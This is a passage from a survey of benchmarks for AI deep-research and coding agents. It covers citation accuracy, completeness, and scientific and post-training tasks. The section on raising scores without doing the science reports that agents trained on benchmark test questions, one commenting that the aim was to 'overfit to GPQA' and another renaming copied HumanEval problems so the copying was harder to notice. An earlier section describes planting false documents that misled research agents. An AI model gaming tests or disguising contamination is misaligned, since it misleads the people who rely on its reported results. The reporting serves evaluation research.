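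Many of the faulty notes never reached the finished report. The agent that assembled the report introduced 84.7% of the errors in it, even though its own work was much more careful than the notes. About 70% of that agent's errors were citation problems, such as a missing source, and the rest were unsupported content. TrajectoryKit, a system that used a much smaller model, had the worse problem of often citing a real source for a precise statistic it had invented.

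### Why the figures differ

The audits disagree partly because they tested different products at different times. They also counted different things:

| Audit | What it tested | The percentages are shares of | Links that would not open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Commercial products and search models | Distinct statement–link pairs | FACT assumes that pages can be retrieved, according to Rao and colleagues |
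| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Products on their public websites | Citations in the answer | Left out (about 15% of sources) |
| Rao and colleagues | Saved outputs and newer search models | Links | Counted as dead, unless the site returned an "access forbidden" error |
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models in one search agent | Sentence–link pairs | Failed the link test, including blocked pages |
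| Haque and colleagues | Four products writing about shares | Claims in the report | Counted as uncheckable |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source systems | Sentences that need a citation | Replaced by the text the agent had saved |

Haque and colleagues' results for Gemini show how much the treatment of uncheckable links can matter. They asked each product to imitate the report formats of two research firms. The cited pages supported 69.6% of Gemini's claims with the first format and 45.0% with the second, but the share of claims with uncheckable links also rose, from 13.1% to 43.3%. If those claims are left out, as DeepTRACE would do, support was 80% and 79%. The figures for all claims are more useful to a customer who needs to check every claim, while those that leave out uncheckable links are more useful to someone who wants to know how well Gemini reads the pages it opens.

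The choice of denominator can make a similar difference within one set of reports. In 50 reports from AI-Q, 87.6% of the citations were good, but only 64.5% of the sentences that needed a citation had adequate support. A system can raise the first percentage by citing less often. FACT's citation accuracy has the same weakness, so Du and colleagues also report the number of effective citations.

### When the sources are false or one-sided

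An agent can cite every source correctly and still reach a false conclusion. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) created false but credible-looking documents for the 100 DeepResearch Bench questions and added them to the material that agents could search, while keeping them off the public web. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely quoted it.

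Two open-source research systems, each tested with three models, never reached the false conclusions when there were no false documents among their sources. With one false document, they adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average, and adding more made little difference. The researchers also gave the documents as files to Gemini Deep Research, which could still search the live web. It was misled in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

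All five models that the researchers used as checkers had rejected every document in the collection as false, and three of them also powered the research systems. The same model could therefore reject a document when asked to check it but accept it during a long research task. The experiment does not show how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers made sure that the agent had access to a false document on the question it was researching.

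The quality of ordinary sources varies as well. In Haque and colleagues' reports in the first firm's format, 39% of Gemini's web citations and 12% of OpenAI's were to sites the researchers considered less trustworthy, such as the social network X. They also used GPT-5.2 to look for errors in the human analysts' reports, which often had no citations, by searching the web for evidence on each claim. It confirmed 76% of the claims in one firm's reports, could not verify 19%, and classified 5% as errors, some of which were only rounding differences. These figures are not comparable with those for the AI reports, because any source on the web could confirm a claim.

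A report can also mislead by leaving things out. DeepTRACE includes 168 debate questions that lean towards one side, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side. By this standard, ChatGPT's deep research with GPT-5 was one-sided on 55% of the questions, Perplexity's on 63%, Gemini's on 80% and Microsoft Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode on 95%. You.com's ARI always covered both sides but had the lowest citation accuracy of the research agents.

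Some of these answers may not have been failures, because someone who asks for the reasons against a policy may want only those reasons. But in one example, ChatGPT gave one-sided answers to both versions of the same debate question. A user who doesn't notice the slant in their own question could easily mistake such a report for a neutral survey of the evidence.

### Correcting the citations

Dead links are the easiest problem to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program called urlhealth that requests a page and, if it is missing, looks for an archived copy. They let three models use it to check and replace their own links while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

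The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because the site blocked automated visitors. When the researchers tried a sample of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, about 2% of GPT-5.1's links would be dead but undetected. The model also has to act on the warnings. The much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that urlhealth had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead.

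Neither urlhealth nor SearchArt's method of building the reference list checks whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. To improve support, Hirsch and colleagues made two separate changes to AI-Q. The first instructed the agent that assembles the report not to use information without a citation, and the second replaced the error-prone research notes with extracts from the original pages. Each change raised the share of adequately supported sentences from 64.5% to about 70%, while the quality score of the reports stayed about the same. The extracts also raised the share of good citations from 87.6% to 94.1%. These are useful gains for such small changes, but about three in ten sentences that needed support still lacked adequate support.

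False sources are the hardest to deal with. Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on one of the open-source systems. Without them, 60% to 76% of its reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. Telling the agent to confirm important claims with independent or primary sources reduced this to between 37% and 57%, and having a second agent check each claim in the finished report reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both lowered the rate to 15% for the best model, but for the weakest it was 62%, slightly higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

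## Are the reports complete, well reasoned and useful to specialists?

A report can support every sentence with a real source and still leave out much of what the reader needs. Judging whether a report is complete takes subject knowledge and time. When Haque and colleagues had experts grade investment reports by hand, each expert spent tens of hours on a single report. Most evaluators therefore write a rubric, or have a model write one, and then have a model grade the reports against it.

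### Marking one report against another

DeepResearch Bench, which also introduced the FACT citation score, is the best-known test of this kind. Du and colleagues began with 96,147 questions that people had asked a chatbot with web search. A model picked out 44,019 that required several rounds of searching and a report, and the team used the topics of these questions to decide how many tasks to include from each of 22 fields. Experts then wrote 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English.

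The score for report quality is called RACE. For each task, the model judge decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability, and writes criteria for each. It then marks two reports on every criterion: the one being tested and a reference report. The weighted marks add up to a total for each report, and the score compares the totals:

RACE score = 100 × tested report's total ÷ (tested report's total + reference report's total)

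If the judge gives the tested report 7.7 out of 10 and the reference 6.3, the score is 55, which means the report earned about 22% more marks than the reference. A score of 50 means they earned equal marks. The score is not the percentage of criteria met. The formula also gives good reports similar scores. If the reference earns 7 out of 10, even a perfect report scores only 59.

The reference reports came from Gemini's deep-research product, running Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. In the first results, from June 2025, Gemini scored 48.9, OpenAI 47.0, Perplexity 42.3 and Grok 40.2. Gemini's score was close to a tie, which is unsurprising because its reports were compared with its own earlier ones. By April 2026, an agent called Xiaoyi DeepResearch led Du and colleagues' leaderboard with 57.0, and Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported 58.0 for DuMate-DeepResearch, an agent from the Chinese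 company Baidu. The best agents now clearly outscore a Gemini report from early 2025, at least when a model is the judge, but this is weak evidence that they would satisfy a specialist. Scores from different periods may also not be comparable, because Du and colleagues replaced the judge with GPT-5.5 in May 2026 and started a separate leaderboard.

### Marking with experts' criteria

The same group's second benchmark, DeepResearch Bench II, replaces reference reports with 9,430 yes-or-no criteria taken from expert-written articles. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found that even the strongest systems met fewer than half of the criteria. Yan and colleagues later reported a score of 62.0% for DuMate.

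People wrote all the criteria in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria that took more than 2,800 hours of work. The writers had strong technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they were not specialists in every field.

One prompt is about whether social media has done society more good than harm. A report earns 5 points if it "identifies at least 5 societal domains", such as politics and mental health, and 3 points if it mentions a law or regulation in at least one of them. It loses 4 points for uncited sweeping statements about mental health. The judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and the final score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total.

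Suppose these were the only three criteria, and a report covered five domains, mentioned no laws and made a few sweeping statements. It would earn 5 points and lose 2 (half the penalty), for a score of 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. If the judge had to answer yes or no and did not penalize the sweeping statements, the same report would score 62.5%.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, puts much more weight on facts. Its 100 tasks average 39 criteria each, about half of which check specific factual claims. A correct fact earns up to 20 points, while a dangerous medical recommendation can lose a report 500, enough to cancel all the points it earned elsewhere.

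The tasks started as real requests to Perplexity's deep-research product in September and October 2025, but a model rewrote them heavily. One loose request about the industrial automation market became a task that specified Saudi Arabia, the years 2015 to 2025, contracts won by Siemens and ABB, and four lessons for a sales representative. The added detail makes marking more consistent, but it removes one of the harder parts of the original job, working out what the user wanted.

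### What the systems do well and badly

Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial products in 2025. Gemini's scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. The most common failures concerned *implicit* criteria, which cover things a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. In tasks with such criteria, these failures made up 45% to 49% of the total. Failures to combine information from several sources made up about a quarter, and problems with clarity 13% to 20%. These shares partly depend on how many criteria of each kind there were.

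Reports were also worse when the task required more reasoning steps. The largest drop was Gemini's, from 71.9% to 66.1%, though Sharma and colleagues describe the drops as sharp.

Systems do better when the prompt states exactly what is wanted. For *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 tasks that state the scope and, where it matters, the audience and format. One asks for a history of artistic styles up to the present day, written as a formal report for undergraduates. They tested 17 systems and checked whether each report covered everything the task asked for. Grok-4 Heavy scored 89.3 out of 100, OpenAI's deep research with o3 scored 85.0, and GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 83.4, so good coverage did not require a special research product.

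To assess depth, the judges compared each report with one from Open Deep Research, an open-source system running GPT-5, and looked for chains of cause and effect, trade-offs and criticism of the evidence. Only Gemini Deep Research and Deerflow+ did better. Wang and colleagues had built Deerflow+ themselves by improving an existing system. Grok-4 Heavy, which had the best coverage, was roughly level with Open Deep Research. Wang and colleagues concluded that most of the systems were "deep searchers" that collected and organised information without analysing it much.

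*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on harder questions. Experts turned 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam into requests for reports and listed what an adequate answer to each should contain. The judge referred to these lists when marking every report on the same 101 items. OpenAI's deep research scored 7.7 out of 10 for format and style and 6.3 for structure, but 5.3 for the soundness of its analysis and 4.7 for fulfilling the request. Reports often did not explain what they covered, left out and assumed.

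Web search sometimes weakened the analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.8 for analysis without web access and 5.4 as a deep-research product, while its score for the reliability of its information rose from 2.2 to 6.0. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. Han and colleagues suggest that drawing on many sources can blur the question and the structure of the argument. The drop is small, but a user with a mainly theoretical question may gain little from deep research.

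On *DRACO*, Perplexity's product with Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 70.5%. Among rival products, Gemini's came next with 59.0%, then OpenAI's with 52.1%. Scores were again higher for presentation (90.3% for Perplexity's product) than for factual accuracy (67.9%) or citations (64.6%). Results also ranged from 90.2% in law to 58.1% on tasks that involved finding a hard-to-locate fact.

Perplexity's win on its own benchmark deserves some suspicion, and OpenAI's entries were models from June 2025, about eight months older than Opus 4.6. But the tasks came from requests where Perplexity's users had been unhappy with an answer, and the company sent a task back for revision if its own product scored above 90%. Both choices should have made the test harder for Perplexity. Newer models have since scored much higher. Steel.dev lists 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic ran that test with a different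 judge, and in the original study Opus 4.6's score ranged from 42.7% to 70.1% depending only on the judge.

The most recent comparison, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), collected 360 reports from nine systems on 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat-DeepResearch.

| System | Model | Responsiveness | Evidence | Reasoning | Synthesis | Readability | Total |
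|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-6 | 93 | 86 | 75 | 74 | 72 | 83 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | LongCat | 94 | 84 | 83 | 79 | 67 | 83 |
| Kimi Researcher | Kimi K3 | 91 | 77 | 70 | 67 | 75 | 79 |
| Claude Research | Claude Opus 5 | 87 | 70 | 52 | 58 | 45 | 67 |
| MiniMax Agent | MiniMax M3 | 84 | 61 | 47 | 46 | 58 | 64 |
| GPT Researcher | GPT-5.5 | 79 | 59 | 36 | 47 | 46 | 59 |
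| DuMate Deep Research | Not disclosed | 83 | 50 | 35 | 38 | 44 | 56 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81 | 46 | 36 | 28 | 33 | 51 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Qwen 3.8 Max | 70 | 40 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 38 |

In the responsiveness column, the judge marked each report separately on whether it did what the task asked, and the best systems now do nearly all of it. For reasoning and synthesis, the judge compared reports in pairs, so each score is relative to the other eight systems and the average is always about 50. ChatGPT's 75 for reasoning therefore can't show whether a specialist would find its reasoning adequate.

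Rankings also change a lot between tests. Gemini's product came first among commercial products in DeepResearch Bench and *ResearchRubrics* in 2025 but eighth here, where it ran on one of Google's lighter models. DuMate, which had reported record scores on both DeepResearch Bench tests, came seventh. Someone choosing a product would do better to try two or three on a question they know well.

### Comparisons with published reviews

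The five rubric-based results above don't include scores for human reports, so they do not show whether a specialist would have scored 70% or 95%. Medicine allows a more direct comparison through *systematic reviews*, in which researchers try to find every study that meets stated conditions and publish the list. An agent's *recall* is the share of those studies that it also finds. In these tests, agents came close to specialists when they screened a fixed set of records and people settled the doubtful cases, but fell far short when they had to find the literature themselves.

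*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical questions already answered by Cochrane, an international organisation known for its strict systematic reviews. Across 720 answers, the chatbots cited an average of 39.2% of the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had included. They cited only 5.0% of those that the reviewers had considered and rejected, so missing studies was a much bigger problem than choosing bad ones.

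Asking the same question twice could also produce a different selection of studies. Of the relevant studies that appeared in at least one of ChatGPT's two answers, 80% appeared in both. For Gemini, the figure was 56%. These were ordinary chatbots, so a deep-research product might have found more relevant studies.

In tests, though, deep-research products have missed most of the papers that experts cite. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers found by seven of these products with those experts had cited on the same topics. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the experts' papers. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.1%. The improvement came mainly from listing more papers, and a larger share of those were not on the experts' lists. Experts also leave out relevant papers, so an agent's extra finds are not all mistakes. But an agent that misses about three-quarters of the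 papers experts chose is not a safe basis for a literature review.

Systems designed for reviews do much better. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an agent that carries out a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of several studies statistically. The agent included five of the seven studies in a published meta-analysis. Its search missed the sixth, and it could not download the full text of the seventh. It also included three studies that the human authors had not. One had appeared after their search ended, and another was a preprint on a website they had not searched. An agent like this could help keep an old review up to date, although one review of seven studies is a very small test.

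In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), agents and people repeated a review of first treatments for advanced bowel cancer. The original included 29 trials, 22 of which were in the registry the agents searched. The new review found all 22 and 17 eligible trials missing from the original. However, the agents agreed to include only 14 trials, 12 of which were in the original. The other ten original trials apparently came from the 100 records, out of 1,784, on which the agents disagreed. The agents saved people from reading almost 1,700 records, but the result would have been much less complete without human review.

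Small changes in the instructions can matter as much as the choice of system. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), a language model wrote database queries for 81 published reviews. The queries retrieved 62% of the relevant papers on average, and 18 of them retrieved none. A better prompt for identifying each review's patients, treatments and outcomes raised the average to 87%, and only three queries found nothing. A failed query looks much like a successful one to someone who doesn't know the literature, so it is worth checking that the results include a few papers known to be relevant.

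### A comparison with investment analysts

Haque and colleagues compared the four products' investment reports with 100 reports on the same 25 companies by professional analysts at two firms. The analysts wrote theirs before the companies announced results for the first two quarters of the 2025 financial year. The products ran on OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning.

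The table compares one firm's analysts with whichever product did best on each measure. GPT-5 gave the quality marks, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

| Measure | Analysts | Best product |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 2.84 | 2.31 (Gemini) |
| Depth of analysis | 3.73 | 3.00 (Gemini) |
| Clear and justified assumptions | 1.91 | 2.00 (Gemini) |
| Error in revenue forecasts | 10.6% | 18.7% (Grok) |
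| Error in operating income forecasts | 5.3% | 16.8% (OpenAI) |
| Error in free cash flow forecasts | 51.9% | 9.5% (Gemini) |
| Share price moved as recommended, after 3 months | 64.5% | 72.7% (Gemini) |
| Share price moved as recommended, after 6 months | 53.3% | 76.9% (OpenAI) |

The analysts explained companies better than the products did and forecast their revenue and income much more accurately. They did badly on free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, and were no better than the products at stating their assumptions.

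The table shows the best of the four products in each row, which favors the products, but after six months all four had predicted the direction of share prices better than the analysts. This is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because the study covered only 25 companies over a short period, the measure excludes every recommendation to hold a share, and in a rising market anyone who mostly recommends buying will seem to have good judgment. The income forecasts are a better test of whether a report's author understands the business, and the analysts' errors on those were less than a third as large as the best product's.

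## How well do coding agents plan experiments, analyse data and reproduce published results?

A program can score much of a coding agent's work, which makes that work easier to test than a written report. The agent can also use these scores to measure its own progress and keep improving.

### The loop that improves a score

An agent raises a score by proposing a change, running it, measuring the result and using it to decide what to try next. A simple example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. It improves the code that trains a small language model. As freeCodeCamp explains, the agent reads a file of rules, edits the training code and trains the model for five minutes. It then reads the score, keeps or undoes the change, records the outcome and starts again. It tries about twelve ideas an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight.

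The agent may edit only one file. It can't install new packages, and it can't change how the program loads data or measures *loss*, the model's error in predicting text. Without these restrictions, the quickest way to lower the loss might be to change how the program calculates it.

An idea that only helps in longer training will look like a failure in a five-minute run. Other changes will look like improvements by chance. If 100 changes make no real difference but each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, the agent will keep about five of them. Repeating the promising runs would catch most of these, but would leave time for fewer ideas.

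Autoresearch always builds on its current best version, so it can get stuck when further improvement requires first accepting a worse one. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps many programs at once. A language model writes variations on the successful ones, software runs and scores these variations, and the better ones become the starting points for the next round.

A search like this can also overfit to the tests it is scored on. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on machine-learning problems, showing it its scores in two experimental settings and keeping a third hidden. Its scores in the visible settings held steady or rose, while its score in the hidden one fell. Simply giving an agent more attempts helped on easier problems, but the gains soon levelled off.

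Someone also has to choose the score the loop uses. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that an agent can't use the loop to pick hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle an open question.

### Reproducing a published study

Reproducing a result is easiest when the agent has the original code and data. CORE-Bench tests this with 270 tasks in which the agent installs the software, runs the analysis and reports the resulting numbers. The best agent solved about a fifth of the hardest tasks in 2024. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, scored 78% with automatic marking and 95% once people had corrected the marking errors.

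PaperBench is much harder, because the agent has to write all the code from the text of a machine-learning paper. It covers 20 papers, with rubrics that the papers' authors helped to write. In OpenAI's first tests, in 2025, machine-learning PhD students and graduates scored 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 27% on the same three. Those results are now only of historical interest, since o1 is several generations old.

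Rerunning the original code can confirm that it produces the published numbers, but not that the finding is true. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes ReplicatorBench, which tests whether agents can replicate findings in the social and behavioural sciences. An agent has to find the right information, *preregister* its analysis (write down the plan before carrying it out), run the analysis, and compare the result with the original claim. Preregistration makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked.

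The center is also developing a test of robustness. Researchers often have several reasonable ways to define a variable or clean a dataset, and their choices can change the conclusion. The test will examine whether agents make these choices consistently and explain them, or vary as much as human analysts do. CORE-Bench does not require agents to make such choices, because the original researchers have already made them.

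### Building a better model

Several tests give an agent a score to improve and let it choose the method. MLE-bench uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 agents had reached medal level in up to 47% of these competitions.

RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under the same time limits. In the original 2024 tests, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high with 32 hours. Today's agents can work usefully for much longer, so experts would probably need more time to overtake them.

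The more recent PostTrainBench tests agents on *post-training*, the process of turning a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The agent receives a small base model, a benchmark on which to improve the model's score, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor, but no starter code. Pairing each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks gives 28 tasks.

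In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent started training it on 203,178 examples, but the job timed out after almost six hours, with training 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed an error caused by a missing configuration file. After this, Gemma solved 28.7% of 150 problems, and a final round of training with 30,000 examples raised that to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees. The agent recovered without help, but estimating the training time at the start would have saved more than half of that time.

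In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first among the agents with an average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the assistants released by the models' own developers. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' gain therefore came from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

Newer agents do considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, includes these results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B:

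| Benchmark | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Developer's own assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
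| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

The untrained model averaged 4.5, so Codex closed about four-fifths of the gap. In March, the best agent closed a little over a third across all four base models. The figures are not directly comparable, but the improvement is large. The agents had far less computing power than the developers, but they had an easier goal because they could train a separate model for each benchmark, while a developer's assistant has to be good at many things.

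Several systems have also improved results on PostTrainBench by organising the agent's work better, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026). DataMaster keeps a tree of different attempts at preparing the training data, and AutoTrainess turns planning, data preparation, training and evaluation into explicit steps.

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench with standard methods. Every agent that Rank and colleagues tested relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The agents put most of their effort into the data and training settings. MLS-Bench, by contrast, tests whether agents can invent a method. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent has to design a better version of one component of a machine-learning system, such as the rule that updates a model during training. The agent can read the code of at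 least three strong methods designed by humans, and its own method has to work in at least three test settings.

The best human methods averaged 42.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, averaged 36.0. On each measure, the best human method scores 50 and the worst scores 0, but the human average is below 50 because different methods win in different settings. Opus beat the human methods in optimization and theory, by 50.1 to 41.3, but trailed them in time-series forecasting, by 29.8 to 42.8. These results are from May 2026, and all the agents tested on the full benchmark have since had stronger successors.

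The agents could run only three tests per task, but four out of five did worse when Lyu and colleagues let them divide a computing budget among up to 20 smaller or larger experiments. Experts who read the submissions found that in most of them the agents had recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new. Both findings suggest that the agents were weaker at deciding what to test than at writing the code.

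Agents have had stronger results on single problems. One example, listed by Kirgis and colleagues, is the automated weak-to-strong researcher of Wen and colleagues (2026), in which agents work in parallel on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The agents outperformed people in a limited comparison. The experiment relies on researchers being able to measure how well the strong model performs after training. In the situation that motivates the work, humans would be the weaker supervisors and might not be able to mark the answers. The result is good evidence that agents can find better training methods when they have a score, but it doesn't show that they could do so without one.

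### Raising a score without doing the science

GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In PostTrainBench, an agent working on GPQA has to improve a small model's ability to answer scientific questions, and the rules forbid training on the test. An agent running MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, downloaded all 448 questions and repeated them ten times in its training data. It wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to "overfit to GPQA". A model trained this way can memorise the answers without getting better at answering other scientific questions.

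Other cases were less obvious. Claude Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to notice. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the BFCL test questions, possibly by mistake, because the website hosting them labels them "train".

Rank and colleagues had a language model check each run's code and data. In one group of agents, it flagged 23 cases of training on test material. Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so most of the cheating should not have raised the published averages.

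One of the paper's most impressive results is that GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own assistant version scored 67%. This result deserves some caution because the same agent had repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions. The 89% run evidently passed the check, but the check can miss things.

Lyu and colleagues found another shortcut. When they removed the limit on model size, some agents beat the best human methods by submitting a larger model rather than a better method. A reader who saw only the score would not notice this, and could miss it just as easily in a finished paper.

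### Choosing how to analyse scientific data

*NatureBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find a good method for a real scientific problem. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Frontis.AI started with about 5,500 papers from *Nature Communications*, *Nature Methods* and eight related journals, and turned 90 of them into tasks. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper's method, and it can't search the web. A program compares the agent's predictions with hidden answers.

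In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 clearly beat the published result on 17.8% of the tasks and matched it on 47.8%. This is impressive for problems ranging from protein biology to physical modelling. But the selection of papers suits coding agents, because every paper had to involve machine learning, public data and a score that a program can calculate.

In 45.5% of the successes, the agent turned the scientific problem into a familiar prediction problem. For example, an agent asked to estimate how strongly a drug binds to a protein might list the properties of both and fit a standard statistical model, without representing the physics. Such a model can predict binding very well without explaining it. The most common cause of failure was choosing the wrong method (45.1%), followed by too little computing power (24.4%). Agents rarely failed because they misunderstood the task.

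A system with a score to guide it can make up for a poor first choice by trying many others. Google's Empirical Research Assistant, described in a 2025 preprint and later in *Nature*, uses a language model to write and rewrite a program, and a search procedure to choose which version to develop next. It found 40 methods for analysing data from single cells that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States better than the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, both problems came with a clear score, and the COVID-19 comparison used past data, so the models were not tested on an epidemic as it unfolded.

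Many analyses have no such score. A biologist who wants to know whether a gene affects a disease, for example, can't check the estimate against a hidden answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) presents a test of the judgments these analyses require, such as whether a pattern reflects biology or noise and whether the data can answer the question. GPT-5.5 scored 12.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.0%.

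*GeneBench-Pro* reports that the agents often completed much of the analysis and noticed warning signs in the data, but failed to change the analysis in response. For example, if the patients' samples went through one machine and the healthy volunteers' through another, an agent might report that the machines give different readings, then compare the two groups anyway. Its code would run correctly, but its estimate would mix the effect of the disease with that of the machine.

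BiomniBench-DA, a set of biomedical data-analysis tasks, has agents submit a record of their work as well as an answer, because the final answer alone may not show where an analysis went wrong. For the benchmark's 50 public tasks, a model judge grades both against an expert's rubric, giving A, B or C on each point (*EvoMaster*, 2026). An agent can lose marks for an unsound step even if it reaches the right conclusion, provided that the record is accurate and the judge interprets the method correctly.

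### Reading laboratory results

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026. OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo prepared the benchmark's 100 tasks from real experiments. The agent has to interpret laboratory data such as microscope images and plates of bacterial colonies, spot errors, and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

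According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks on average, up from 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its remaining mistakes could still ruin an experiment. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns in a genetic test of bacterial colonies, but matched them to the wrong experiments and selected the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. OpenAI cautions that the higher score does not mean the model's judgment is reliable in a laboratory.

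### Planning the next experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether agents can decide what a laboratory should do next. Each of the 20 tasks contains the records a real team had when it faced a decision in drug discovery or genomics. The agent recommends a next step, and the researchers mark the recommendation on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria drawn from what the team decided.

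GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Across all five agents, the success rate was 47% for identifying what something was, but 21% for choosing, ranking or committing to an option. No agent exceeded 9% on criteria about designing experiments, and none met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

One task concerned a compound that kills cells and strongly activates a signalling pathway soon after treatment. The pathway might cause the cells to die, or it might just switch on at the same time. Four of the five agents designed an experiment that could show which was true, but ranked it second. When the researchers told Astra to put the experiment that could "tell a cause from a bystander" first, its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

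One-sentence hints also corrected the main decision in four other tasks. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably use it. The hints added no biology, but the one about the bystander nearly gave away the answer, and the researchers ran each hinted task only once. Other biologists might also have chosen a different first experiment. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which offers to produce such tasks for AI developers and so benefits if agents seem to need them. Even so, the agents' repeated failure to put a decisive experiment first is a serious weakness.

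Following a plan through a series of real experiments is harder still. AI Scientists' Last Exam, which an international team released in November 2026, connected seven models to automated laboratories to run 4,079 experiments. One kind of task required the agent to mix solutions to match a target colour, usually within 12 rounds. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs met the strict standard, though 12 rounds are not many for that number of ingredients and a chemist might miss the target too. GPT-5.5 scored 90.7 for optimization in a simulated laboratory but 16.5 with real equipment, a large enough difference to make simulation a poor guide to how an agent will do in a laboratory.

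In some runs, the researchers secretly made the equipment dispense the wrong amounts partway through. The agents got back to the target in 12 of the 20 runs where this had a real effect. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. DeepTech also reports that Kimi noticed the inconsistency but attributed it to noise, and never recovered. As in GeneBench-Pro, the agents noticed a problem but continued with an analysis that the problem had made invalid.

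### What to delegate and what to check

Agents can now dependably rerun a published analysis when the code and data are available, fix the software errors that get in the way, and tune a standard model to improve a fixed score. For this work, a researcher mostly needs to check that the reproduced numbers match the published ones, or that the tuned model does well on data the agent has never had access to, even through the web.

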